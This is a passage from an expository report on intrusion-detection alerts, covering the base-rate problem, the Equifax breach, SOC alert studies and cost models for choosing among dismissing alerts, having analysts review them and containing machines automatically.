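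Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested the approach on intruders' traffic, using 17,577 TLS connections from 62 recordings of incidents that involved Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use to control hijacked computers. They counted a connection as command-and-control traffic if it went to an address on a published list of attackers' servers. Their models used sizes, timing and details of the opening exchange. They kept all the connections from each recording on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that information about the test data would not leak into training.

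To measure how much leakage matters, the researchers then broke their own rules. They counted how often each server fingerprint appeared across the whole dataset, including the test data, and used those counts as a model input. The score for models that used the opening exchange rose by 0.28. Some fingerprints appeared almost only in attacks, so the counts helped reveal which test examples were attacks, information a detector would not have about a new attack.

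The score in question is F1, which combines precision and the detection rate:

> F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Without leakage, the best combination of models had an F1 score of 0.878 out of 1. But 55.1% of the connections in the dataset were attacks, so a program that labelled every connection an attack would have a precision of 0.551 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.711. That proportion of attacks was also unrealistic. Many of the connections were repeated contacts between the same machines, and when the researchers counted each pairing once per recording, only 4.2% were attacks.

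At a false positive rate of 1%, a model trained on both kinds of evidence caught 13.2% of the command-and-control connections, while the combination with the best F1 caught none. When simulated attackers made their traffic resemble harmless connections in both timing and opening exchange, every model's F1 fell to about 0.07. The simulation assumed perfect imitation, so real attackers would probably do less well. The disguise would also slow their control of a hijacked computer, because they would have to contact it irregularly and less often.

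These results cover one attack tool, and most of the recordings date from 2022. The harmless traffic came from the same recordings, not from a working company's network. The labels were incomplete, since 20 of the 62 recordings contained no TLS connection to any listed address. Even so, the study is closer to an intrusion detector's real job than the tests on websites and applications. Its models would have missed most of the attack traffic, even at a false positive rate that is high for a busy network.

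Nguyen-Huu and colleagues recommend using such models to narrow down the traffic that analysts review, not to block connections automatically. That is reasonable if the analysts can also get the decrypted contents or the records of the computer involved. An analyst who has only the network record works from the same sizes, times and fingerprints as the model, and may have no better basis for a verdict.

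### Equifax's blind inspection device

Equifax, one of the three big US credit reporting companies, had a device to inspect its network traffic, including encrypted traffic. In 2017 the device was letting encrypted traffic through uninspected while attackers stole personal data on at least 145.5 million people. The fullest account here is GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office. It relies on documents and interviews from Equifax and its consultant, and GAO did not check the company's security itself.

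On 13 May 2017 the attackers used a software flaw that had been public since March to enter a website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They sent commands to other systems over encrypted connections that the website already used. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords in one data store and used them to get into 48 databases unrelated to the website. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the results out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections. The attack lasted about 76 days.

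The inspection device needed a valid certificate to decrypt the traffic, but the certificate had expired, and the device let through traffic it could no longer inspect. On 29 July an administrator doing routine checks found the problem and replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator noticed system commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked several internet addresses that day and took the website offline the next day, after more suspicious activity.

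Official accounts differ on how long the device had been unable to inspect encrypted traffic, but both indicate that the problem lasted throughout the attack. According to GAO, the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, or roughly a year before its discovery. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarises an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, gives 19 months. It also reports that Equifax had more than 300 expired certificates, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Equifax disputed many of the committee's factual findings, according to SiliconANGLE (2018).

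Equifax's analysts had no alert from this device to judge, unlike the British Library's staff, who had a correct alert and misjudged it. More analysts, better training or a rule that a person must approve every decision would not have helped Equifax's analysts find the attack in traffic that the device never decrypted. An analyst who saw no alerts could easily have concluded that the network was safe.

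Investigators could later reconstruct the theft because the servers' logs had recorded the attackers' commands and the attackers had not erased the logs. Connections between machines also remained visible because, as the Shostack + Friends Blog points out, encryption protects contents but not the record of who contacts whom. The blog asks whether anyone would have noticed the website's server connecting to so many extra databases. An anomaly detector using flow records might have flagged these connections if it had learned which databases the server normally used.

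An organisation can also treat an absence of alerts as a warning. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher quoted by Tech Monitor, remarked that 67 of Equifax's web applications could not have produced any detector alerts for almost two years, and that a company needs a process to notice such a gap. Software can check every day whether a device is still decrypting traffic and when its certificates expire, and alert an analyst to a problem with the device. Such an alert would be far easier to judge than a suspicious connection.

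Equifax could also have set the device to block any traffic it could not decrypt. Consumers would then have lost access to the website as soon as the certificate expired, and someone would probably have noticed within hours. Companies often avoid this setting because an expired certificate can shut down a working service, but without it, Equifax's website stayed up while the device failed to inspect encrypted traffic.

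## Why nearly every alert is false

Equifax's analysts got no alerts from the device that should have exposed the attack, but most SOCs get too many alerts, nearly all of them false, because harmless activity vastly outnumbers intrusions. A detector that wrongly flags even a tiny fraction of millions of harmless events produces many false alerts, and attacks are so rare that it produces few true ones even if it catches them all.

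### Axelsson's argument

Precision, the share of alerts that are real, depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f. Of all the cases a detector examines, a share b × d are attacks that raise an alert, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless cases that raise one. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives:

> precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. For the 1,000 login sessions in the earlier example, with b = 2%, d = 90% and f = 5%, it gives 27%, the same result as counting the alerts.

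People tend to ignore the base rate when they estimate such probabilities, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) illustrated it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

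Axelsson then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Suppose a detector flags all 20 of these records and wrongly flags just 1 in 100,000 of the others. That makes 20 true alerts and about ten false ones, so only two alerts in three are real. Other settings give these results:

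| Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of attacks barely changes precision, but a false positive rate 100 times higher brings it close to zero. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate is what limits a detector's usefulness. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this standard with published tests. The best signature detectors came close to 1 in 100,000, while anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most research detectors that did not use signatures still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100.

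Axelsson's result depends on a guess about how often intrusions happen, and on what counts as one case. Erbacher calculated that wrongly flagging 0.37% of packets on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. This assumes that a person reviews a separate alert for every flagged packet, which no SOC would attempt. A detector that gives each computer one score a day has far fewer chances to be wrong.

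### A firm with one severe intrusion a year

Suppose a firm has 10,000 computers and its detector scores each one once a day, or 3.65 million scores a year. The firm suffers one severe intrusion a year, which is visible on one computer on one day. The detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The firm can expect 0.9 true alerts a year and about 3,650 false ones, or ten a day. About one alert in 4,060 is real. Improving the detector changes this as follows:

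| Detector | False alerts a year | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3,650 | 1 in 4,060 |
| Detection rate of 100% | 3,650 | 1 in 3,650 |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 365 | 1 in 410 |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 37 | 1 in 42 |

For half the alerts to be real, the firm could have only 0.9 false alerts a year, a false positive rate of about 1 in 4 million.

The alerts are still informative. Before an alert, the chance that a given computer shows the intrusion on a given day is 1 in 3.65 million. An alert makes that chance about 900 times higher. But an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.98% of the time and would miss every intrusion.

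The assumption that the intrusion shows on one computer for one day is pessimistic. The attackers at Equifax were active for 76 days. If the firm's intruder were visible on five computers for ten days, the detector would raise about 45 true alerts, and one alert in 82 would be real. The analysts would also have many chances to catch the intruder instead of one.

### The alerts of a real SOC

Yang and colleagues could check the base-rate argument against real records because the supercomputing centre they studied had kept both its alerts and its investigators' reports. They collected 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and read reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002, 11 of which happened in the period the alerts covered. To match alerts to attacks, they searched for alerts from the day of each attack that involved the attackers'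 or victims' addresses.

They then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last 20 months by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In that attack, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Without that attack, only 13 of the 14.4 million alerts would have come from successful attacks, or about one in 1.1 million. The 0.01% figure is therefore little help in predicting how many alerts the next attack will cause.

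The failed attempts were mostly scans, in which outsiders looked for machines they could break into. The researchers identified these attempts from the records of the centre's automatic blocking tool, which acts only on patterns it can recognise with high confidence. They identified the benign triggers by going through each type of alert with two of the centre's analysts. About 2.7 million of these triggers came from companies the centre had hired to test its security, and 2.6 million were mostly notices that the monitor had failed to log something. Another 1.4 million arose because the centre hosted websites for partner organisations, which looked like a sign of hijacked machines.

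Nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained, and some may have come from unnoticed attacks. The monitor also detected only seven of the 11 known attacks. Account owners or other outside sources reported the other four. The centre's network is unusually open because researchers from all over the world log in to it. A company with a closed network might get a different mix of alerts.

### What analysts mean by a false alert

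Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in SOCs and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated, from impression rather than measurement, that 99% of the SOC's alerts were false positives. One survey respondent reported one real threat in every 100 alerts, but another reported 50 in every 200.

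When the researchers asked what made an alert false, analysts distinguished a detector's mistakes from benign triggers. Outdated versions of Java, for example, set off many alerts at companies that still depend on them. The detector correctly flags the software as vulnerable, but the company already knows and has accepted the risk. The researchers concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, and that counting them as errors makes detectors look worse than they are.

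It is not always clear whether a false alert is a fault in the rule. One customer of a security operations center (SOC) sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. Every sale raised an alert. The rule had matched exactly the words it was written to detect, but nothing resembling an attack had happened. The SOC couldn't switch the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

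Different kinds of false alert need different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a careless rule. For failed attempts, *Ruling the Unruly* suggests rules that also check the server's reply, which can show whether an attacker got in. One rule in the paper reported every attempt to reach the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites, and most of its false positives involved servers that did not have ColdFusion. Recognising benign triggers requires knowledge of the organisation, such as which scanners it has approved, and analysts often lack this knowledge. In one SOC that Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts investigated a surge of strange traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team sat next to them and did not know about it either.

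These categories also make supervised classifiers harder to train. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to treat failed attempts and benign triggers as attacks may produce even more irrelevant alerts. If developers label these events harmless instead, the model may learn to ignore patterns that also appear in successful attacks.

The definition of a real attack can change precision more than improving the detector. If the supercomputing centre counted failed attempts as real attacks, its precision would rise from 0.01% to 27% with the same alerts. Precision can also be high when the target is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors a company's AI agents and filters their sessions before people review them. Analysts judged 34% of the reviewed sessions to be true positives, mostly exposed passwords and keys. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, such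 as the company's own security tests, and 49% were false positives. Exposed passwords are a routine problem, so these figures are weak evidence about alerts for severe breaches.

### How test scores hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly, is almost useless when attacks are rare. The example firm's detector is 99.9% accurate. A program that never raised an alert would miss every attack but score 99.99997%, because it would be wrong only once in 3.65 million cases. Erbacher argues that researchers should not use accuracy at all, because it gives a correctly ignored packet the same weight as a detected attack. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, found that papers still report accuracy but rarely the number of false alerts per hour or day.

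Precision is more informative, but only if the test data has a realistic base rate. Researchers often use data with many more attacks than a real network would see, partly because a realistic sample would contain too few to measure anything. Erbacher cites a test set in which 40% of the cases were attacks. The example firm's detector would score very differently on different test sets:

| Share of cases that are attacks | Precision |
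|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 3.65 million (the firm) | 0.02% |

A buyer who saw only the top row would expect about one in 900 alerts to be false, but would get thousands of false alerts for each real one.

Averages can also hide poor precision. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) tested models on a dataset with few attacks. Some models had a weighted average F1 score of 0.97, which counts attacks and harmless cases in proportion to their numbers. Their F1 score for attacks alone was 0.59, and 57% of their alerts were false. On a dataset with similar numbers of attacks and harmless cases, the two scores were nearly the same.

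The ROC curve, another common measure, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Neither rate depends on the base rate, so the curve looks the same however rare attacks are. The example firm could only use the far left of the chart, where the false positive rate is below about 0.1%. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends plotting precision against the detection rate instead, but this helps only if the test data has a realistic base rate.

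Erbacher found that papers use "false alarm rate" for three different measures: the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, the share of alerts that are false, and the share of attacks missed. For the example firm, these would be 0.1%, 99.98% and 10%.

### Combining weak signals

A SOC can raise precision by waiting for several signs of trouble on the same computer. Suppose the example firm has three weak detectors, each of which flags half of intrusions and 1% of harmless cases. One detector alone would raise 36,500 false alerts a year. Now suppose the firm acts only when at least two detectors flag the same computer on the same day. If the detectors' errors are independent, the firm still catches half of intrusions but gets only about 1,090 false alerts a year, because two detectors rarely flag the same harmless case.

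In practice, the detectors' mistakes are often related. If a maintenance job set off all three detectors in one of every 1,000 cases, it would add 3,650 false alerts a year and more than quadruple the total, to about 4,740. The covariance problem therefore applies to harmless activity as well as to attacks.

Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues already had more confidence in alerts that drew on several sources than in those from a single detector. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, systematically tested the idea of combining evidence on eight sets of alerts. They ranked each alert by its severity and by the pattern of other alerts around it, such as how many different types had occurred on the same computer within an hour.

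In the dataset with the lowest share of real alerts, 44 out of 9,186, the combined ranking put 43 of the 44 in the top 10%. Ranking by severity alone would have put about 29 there. Nearly 5% of the alerts in the top 10% were real, compared with 0.5% in the full list. If the ranking worked equally well at the example firm, analysts would read one alert a day instead of ten, and about one in 415 would be real.

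The variety of alert types on a machine was the best single clue, whereas the rarity of an alert type did no better than chance on average. Yang and colleagues had found that all three attacks they examined produced unusually rare combinations of alerts. Their score added up the rarity of every alert type on a machine, so it also rose with variety, which may explain why their result differed.

Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the attack in the eighth was also simulated. The best version of the ranking scored each alert using the alerts before and after it, which meant waiting about half an hour. Using only earlier alerts made the ranking considerably worse. An intruder could spread an attack over several days to keep its alerts apart, though a single step often triggers several rules at once.

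Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's systems. Rules that judged each event separately found 73% of attacks, but with 4,640 false alerts a day. Another method gave each person or machine a running risk score r between 0 and 1. Each new signal had a weight w, which was lower if its rule fired often, and raised the score to:

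> new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

For example, two signals with a weight of 0.5 each raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. The score halves every six hours if no further signals arrive. This method found 49% of attacks with at most ten false alerts a day, the same number as the example firm gets.

The simulation favoured such methods because it recorded every system completely and linked each event to the right person and machine. Making the simulated company ten times larger halved the share of attacks that analysts could find within the same limit. When Canale tried the methods on real Los Alamos National Laboratory login records that contained a staged intrusion, the methods found the intruders within the limit only once.

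## When human review is worth its cost

The example firm gets about ten alerts a day, and roughly one in 4,060 is real. An analyst could read every alert for a year and find at most one real one. The firm could avoid paying the analyst by ignoring the alerts or by letting the software isolate every computer it flags. Human review is worth paying for only if it costs less than either alternative, counting damage as well as wages.

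### The argument for supervision

The case for putting a person between the detector and the response rests on five premises:

1. Most alerts are false.
2. Acting on a false alert is costly, because it shuts down a working system.
3. Ignoring alerts risks a severe loss.
4. A person has information that the detector lacks, and can use it to tell real alerts from false ones.
5. A person can do this before the intruder has done most of the damage.

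The first premise follows by arithmetic from the base rate and the detector's error rates. The third is partly arithmetic, since the expected loss is the chance of a breach times its cost, but both numbers need evidence. The other three are factual claims that may be true only in some organisations. For instance, isolating a receptionist's laptop costs little, while isolating the payment server may cost a great deal.

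Premises 1 to 3 suggest that containing everything and ignoring everything are both expensive, but review could still be worse than either. The case for review depends on premises 4 and 5, and the evidence for these is mixed. A person who knows the organisation can recognise many benign triggers, but one who has only the network record of an encrypted connection has no more information than the model. The British Library's staff had two days between their alert and the theft, and still misjudged the alert.

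### Three ways to treat an alert

The choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert is real
- L, the loss from a breach that nobody stops
- c, the cost of containing something harmless
- k, the cost of having an analyst review the alert
- r, the chance that the analyst recognises a real attack

Each way of treating the alert has an expected cost, meaning its average cost over many similar alerts.

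| Choice | What the firm pays for | Expected cost per alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Dismiss** | The breach, if the alert is real | pL |
| **Review** | The analyst's time, plus the breach if the analyst misses it | k + p(1 − r)L |
| **Contain automatically** | The disruption, if the alert is false | (1 − p)c |

Review beats dismissal when its expected cost is lower. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides and dividing by rL gives the condition on p:

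> k + p(1 − r)L < pL, so p > k / (rL)

Automatic containment beats review when:

> (1 − p)c < k + p(1 − r)L, so p > (c − k) / (L(1 − r) + c)

The firm should therefore dismiss alerts with a very low p, review those in the middle band and contain those with a high p. The middle band exists only if review is cheap compared with wrong containment. When L is much larger than c, k must be less than about r × c.

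### The example firm's costs

Suppose that L = $5 million, c = $2,000, k = $50 and r = 0.8.

The breach loss is close to the $4.99 million global average in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). That average comes from 602 breached organisations in 16 countries, and the US average was $11.5 million, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

The review cost is consistent with the figures in *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs. The paper estimates the full cost of an analyst's hour at $59 to $101, depending on seniority, and the time spent on an alert at 10, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on severity. Reviewing an alert therefore costs about $11, $34 or $83. The wages come from US government statistics, but the times come from the researchers' own experience, which senior practitioners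 checked.

The value of r is slightly below the 85–90% that *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that investigate security incidents, reports for tier 2 analysts. The $2,000 cost of wrong containment is invented, and it is the weakest of the four numbers because the real cost varies so much between machines.

With these values, review is the cheapest option when p is between about 0.00125% (one alert in 80,000) and 0.195% (one in 514). For the firm's alerts, p is about 0.025%, well within this range. Dismissing one of these alerts costs $1,233 on average, reviewing it costs $297, and containing it automatically costs almost $2,000.

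The table shows each policy's annual cost at different frequencies of severe breach. It leaves out breaches that raise no alert, because they cost the same under all three policies.

| Severe breaches | Dismiss all | Review all | Contain all |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | $4.5 million | $1.08 million | $7.3 million |
| One in 5 years | $900,000 | $363,000 | $7.3 million |
| One in 10 years | $450,000 | $273,000 | $7.3 million |
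| One in 20 years | $225,000 | $228,000 | $7.3 million |
| One in 50 years | $90,000 | $201,000 | $7.3 million |

Review breaks even with dismissal at about one breach every 20 years. With one breach a year, even poor analysts would be worth employing, because they would need to recognise only about 4% of real attacks to beat dismissal. That threshold rises to about 41% with one breach every ten years.

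If the firm had no analysts, its cheapest policy would be to ignore every alert. Containing an alert costs less on average than dismissing it only when p exceeds c / (L + c), or 0.04%, and p is below that for the firm's alerts.

### When automatic containment is cheaper

Automatic containment is the firm's cheapest choice if c is below about $297. Isolating a computer for hours may cost more than that, but making someone log in again probably doesn't. The firm could therefore reasonably respond to the same alert by requiring a new login automatically and having a person decide whether to isolate the computer.

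A larger potential loss also favours automation, because the analysts miss one real attack in five and each miss then costs more. Above about $40 million a breach, the firm would do better to isolate ten computers a day automatically than to rely on its analysts. The severity of a breach alone is therefore not a reason to have a person judge alerts, though it is a good reason not to ignore them.

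Improving the detector has a similar effect. With a false positive rate of 0.01% instead of 0.1%, about 0.24% of alerts would be real, which is above the upper limit for review. The firm would then wrongly isolate one computer a day, which would cost $730,000 a year. Reviewing the same alerts instead would cost about $918,000 a year, nearly all of it from attacks the analysts missed.

Better ranking can leave fewer alerts in the middle band by moving some above it and others below it. If the ranking by Uetz and colleagues worked as well at the firm as in their best-known test case above, about 0.24% of the alerts in the top tenth would be real, so the firm should contain all the alerts in that tenth automatically. Only about 0.0006% of the remaining alerts would be real, so the firm should dismiss them. No alerts would be left for the analysts, and the total cost would fall from $1.08 million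 to about $830,000 a year.

That conclusion depends heavily on one alert, the only one of the test's 44 real alerts that ranked outside the top tenth. If three had ranked there, reviewing the lower alerts would have been worthwhile. Most firms never see nearly enough real attacks to know whether their own ranking would put one in 44 or three in 44 outside the top tenth.

### What the formulas assume about analysts

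The formulas assume that the analyst sometimes misses attacks but never orders containment on a false alert. But according to *SIR-Bench*, tier 2 analysts correctly reject only 70–80% of false alerts. If the analyst wrongly orders containment on a share w of false alerts, the cost of review rises by (1 − p)wc.

If w is 0.2, the cost of reviewing one of the firm's alerts rises from $297 to $696, and review pays only between about 0.011% and 0.155%. The firm's alerts are still within that range, but the break-even point moves from one breach in 20 years to about one in two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because analysts often pass a doubtful alert to a colleague instead of isolating the machine, which adds the cost of another review rather than $2,000.

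The extra term also makes premise 4 precise. An analyst who ordered containment for 80% of alerts at random would have an r of 0.8, but w would also be 0.8. Reviewing an alert would then cost about $1,896, far more than ignoring it. Random guessing averages the costs of dismissal and containment and adds the analyst's wages, so it always costs more than the cheaper of the two. An analyst adds information only if r is greater than w, and a SOC that measures only how many attacks its analysts catch knows r but not w.

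Slow analysts lower the effective value of r. If an intruder has done half the damage by the time the analyst acts, an r of 0.8 is effectively 0.4.

The formulas also treat each real alert as the only chance to stop a breach. An intruder may set off dozens, in which case dismissing one does not cost $5 million. The firm should then count costs per intrusion, not per alert, or it will exaggerate the value of acting on each alert.

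Another option is to wait for more alerts, which improves the evidence but gives a real intruder more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long an organisation should wait before acting on a signal about a user. The best policy is hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler one that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than some common ones, such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

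### What expected cost leaves out

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5 million. But a firm that would be bankrupted by the larger loss can't treat the two as equal, because it would not survive long enough for its losses to average out.

Suppose the example firm has one severe intrusion a year, and one in 100 of the intrusions it fails to stop would bankrupt it. Over 20 years, the chance of bankruptcy would be about 18% if the firm ignored its alerts, 5% if it reviewed them and 2% if it contained every one. The firm might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to reduce that chance, as people do when they buy insurance. But containing every alert would cost an extra $6.2 million a year, which could be more likely to bankrupt a small firm than an intrusion would.

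L also includes only the firm's own losses. In the Equifax breach, much of the harm fell on consumers who had no say in how the company protected its network. A firm that minimises its own costs will therefore spend less on preventing breaches than is best for society, unless fines or lawsuits make it pay for the harm to others.

The other gap is that nobody knows how often a particular firm will suffer a severe breach. Many firms have never had one, and a clean record says surprisingly little. If breaches happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is:

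> e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, ten years without a breach are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3 a year, or roughly one breach every three years. They are also compatible with one breach a century. The example firm's break-even point, one breach in 20 years, lies between those rates, so the firm can't decide from ten clean years whether to employ analysts. It would need about 60 clean years to rule out a rate above the break-even point.

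Six firms could pool ten years of records to get the same amount of evidence, but only if their risks were similar. The rule also holds only if a firm notices its breaches and the rate stays constant, which is doubtful when attackers keep changing their methods.

The firm can still compare what it would lose by guessing wrong. If it pays for review and no breach ever comes, it wastes about $182,500 a year. If it ignores its alerts and the true rate is 0.3 a year, it loses about $900,000 a year more than it would with review. A cautious manager could use this comparison to justify the analysts without claiming to know the rate. The argument is weaker than it looks because a manager could use it to defend almost any precaution against a rare disaster. It supports review here only because review is cheap and the analysts are assumed to catch 80% of attacks.

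### Singapore's probability and severity matrix

Singapore's AI governance framework offers a simpler way to choose between human approval, human monitoring and full automation. The PDPC asks organisations to place a decision in a two-by-two matrix by the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. The framework works through one example, an online shop that recommends food to its customers. A bad recommendation does little harm, so the shop falls in the low-severity row and can leave humans out of the loop whether mistakes are common or rare.

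| | Low probability of harm | High probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **High severity** | No mode given | No mode given |
| **Low severity** | Human-out-of-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |

Severe breaches belong in the top left cell of the matrix, where the framework gives no answer, though it offers some hints elsewhere. It recommends that safety-critical systems let a person take control, or shut down safely where human control is impossible. It also describes Suade Labs, whose software analyses financial regulation. Suade keeps a human in the loop because mistakes could be expensive for its customers and interpreting the results takes expert knowledge. The second reason matches premise 4, but the matrix doesn't include it.

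Later guidance comes closer to filling the top row. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) adopted the same three modes in its guide to AI governance. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the guide recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems.

This is good advice for the example firm as described, because review is by far the cheapest policy. But suppose wrong containment cost $200 instead of $2,000. The breach would be as likely and as severe as before, so the decision would stay in the same cell, but automatic containment would now be cheaper than review. If breaches came once in 50 years, the decision would also stay in that cell, but dismissal would be cheapest. The best policy therefore depends on c, k and r as well as on probability and severity.

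A detector also doesn't fit neatly into one cell, because the matrix classifies decisions by the harm they cause and a detector can make two kinds of wrong decision. Automatically dismissing an alert is very unlikely to do harm, though the harm could be severe, whereas automatically containing a computer is almost certain to do harm, but only $2,000 worth. If the firm treated $2,000 as low severity and followed the shop example, it would let the software contain everything, at a cost of $7.3 million a year. The bottom row of the matrix doesn't account for the fact that many small harms can add up to more than a single severe harm.

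Singapore's 2020 framework mentions whether harm is reversible as well as whether human approval is feasible, and Singapore has since given such factors more weight. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The new framework builds on the 2020 one, according to the government's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. The new framework is more useful for a security operations centre (SOC) because it distinguishes between the individual actions a system can take and includes checks on the quality of human judgement.

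### Other cost models of SOC work

Several models from 2026 quantify the same choice, and their results seem to conflict on whether people should review alerts, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about p and about what happens to unreviewed alerts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, consider only whether to escalate an alert or close it. They recommend escalation when the chance of an attack exceeds:

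> cost of a false escalation / (cost of a false escalation + cost of a missed attack)

This is almost the same as the boundary between dismissal and review for an analyst who never misses an attack. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false escalation, which gives a threshold of 9.1%. On a standard set of test data, they compared this threshold with the usual 50%, after adjusting the model's scores to behave like real probabilities. With one type of model, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false escalations rose from 12,034 to 18,007. (They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a score between 45% and 55%, but it has no effect, because those alerts are already above the threshold.)

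The ratio of ten to one is far too low for severe breaches. It gives a threshold of 9.1%, at which the example firm would close every alert, since only 0.025% are real. The firm's own ratio is $5 million to $50, or 100,000 to one, which gives a threshold of 0.001%. The researchers tried ratios from five to 20. They also simulated the analysts by applying thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how people would decide.

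In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) model a system that acts automatically on any alert that nobody reviews. They assume that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alerts. Raising the share of alerts that analysts review from 12% to 100% cuts the false positive rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowers the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%, which seems to count against human review.

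In this model, the base rate of attacks is 2%. Compared with automation, full human review of 1,000 cases would avoid about 116 wrongful actions but miss 1.7 more attacks. At the example firm's prices, the wrongful actions would cost about $230,000 and the missed attacks $8.6 million, so automation would be much cheaper. Automation is also the better choice under the three bands, because about 12% of the model's alerts are real, far above the upper limit of 0.195%. This result does not apply to the example firm.

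Under Aljumaily and colleagues' formulas, the cheapest policy is to review either every alert or none, although they suggest that reviewing only some is best. The researchers assume that analysts pick alerts at random, so each extra review brings the same average cost and benefit. Partial review makes sense when alerts differ in p and analysts review those in the middle band. The researchers acknowledge that reviewing the highest-scoring alerts first would change their results, and that failures of the automatic response would strengthen the case for human review.

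Canale simulated a more realistic kind of automation, in which a language model could isolate a machine, close an alert or pass it to a person. Over two days with 73 attacks, this policy contained 17 attacks, while human review of every alert contained 32.

| | Human reviews every alert | Language model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks contained** | 32 | 17 |
| **Median time to containment** | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
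| **Human reviews a day** | 76 | 6 |
| **Wrongful isolations a day** | Not given | 2 |

The model acted faster but closed alerts about real attacks. At the example firm's prices, it would save $3,500 a day on reviews but lose $4,000 a day to wrongful isolations, a net loss of $500 a day even before counting the attacks it missed. Requiring the model to be 95% confident instead of 80% only reduced wrongful isolations to 1.3 a day. Canale describes a delay for the human reviewers but no error rate, which probably makes them look better than they are.

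Casoria and colleagues examine when a language model would save a security operations center money. They find that if analysts check all the model's work, most setups lose money, and only the most accurate models with low start-up costs save any. The savings are far larger without human review. However, their main calculations assume that someone always catches the model's mistakes, which is unrealistic when nobody reviews its work. The accuracy figures also come largely from multiple-choice tests of now-obsolete models, so newer models may do better.

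The paper deals with uncaught mistakes in a separate calculation. If a breach costs $10.22 million, full automation with the paper's most accurate model saves money only if it causes less than about one extra breach every seven years. By the rule of three, a SOC would have to run the system for about 21 years without such a breach to show that it met this limit.

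## How well people judge alerts

The cost estimate for the example firm assumed that its analysts recognise 80% of real attacks and order containment for few harmless alerts. How closely real analysts match this depends partly on how often they see an attack and whether a machine has already shown them its classification of the alert.

### Analysts working without AI

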